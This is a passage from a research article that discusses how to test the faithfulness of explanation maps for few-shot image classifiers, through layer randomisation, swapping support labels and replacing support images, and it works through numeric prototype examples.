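| Support images | follow the change in the prototypes | De Marinis and colleagues removed support pixels |

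Liao and colleagues randomised FRN's convolutional layers from the first to the last and found that SFAM's maps changed and no longer located the bird. They show this in one figure and don't measure the change. The result is weak evidence about SFAM's weights, because the method sums feature maps that come from the randomised layers. Even an unweighted sum of those feature maps would have changed.

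Varying the support labels would be a more revealing test, and it requires no retraining. If classes A and B swap labels in the earlier example, the predicted class of the query (5, 2) changes from A to B. The correct contrast changes sign, but SFAM's weights stay at (1, 0) for both classes. SFAM would therefore fail this test on the example, although it passes the encoder test.

One can also mix the labels instead of swapping them. Suppose class 1 has the support embeddings (2, 1) and (2, −1), and class 2 has (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which gives the prototypes (2, 0) and (0, 2) from the first example. If (2, −1) and (1, 2) exchange labels, the prototypes become (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights of the contrast change from (4, −4) to (2, 2), so evidence in the second coordinate counts for class 1 instead of against it. One can calculate the correct change exactly for a prototypical network,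 which is an advantage over the original tests, where nobody knows how much a faithful map should change.

The nearest published equivalent concerns an ordinary classifier with trained prototypes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains a vision transformer's decisions by the contributions of image parts and pairs of parts. When the researchers reset the class prototypes to random values, the rank correlation between the old and new contributions was about 0 for both birds and aircraft. Accuracy on birds fell from 92.0 to 1.5 per cent. Resetting some of the encoder's blocks as well changed little, but this is weak evidence that the explanations depend on the encoder, because they were already uncorrelated with the originals.

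Tests that replace support images need more care. De Marinis and colleagues measured how removing support pixels changed the segmentation, not how it changed the explanation. A faithful map may stay much the same when one photograph of a species is replaced with another. Queries that show a single object would also bring back the confounding that Yona and Greenfeld found in the original tests. A query that contains two objects would avoid this. The map should mark whichever object the support images show, so replacing them with images of the other object should move the map.
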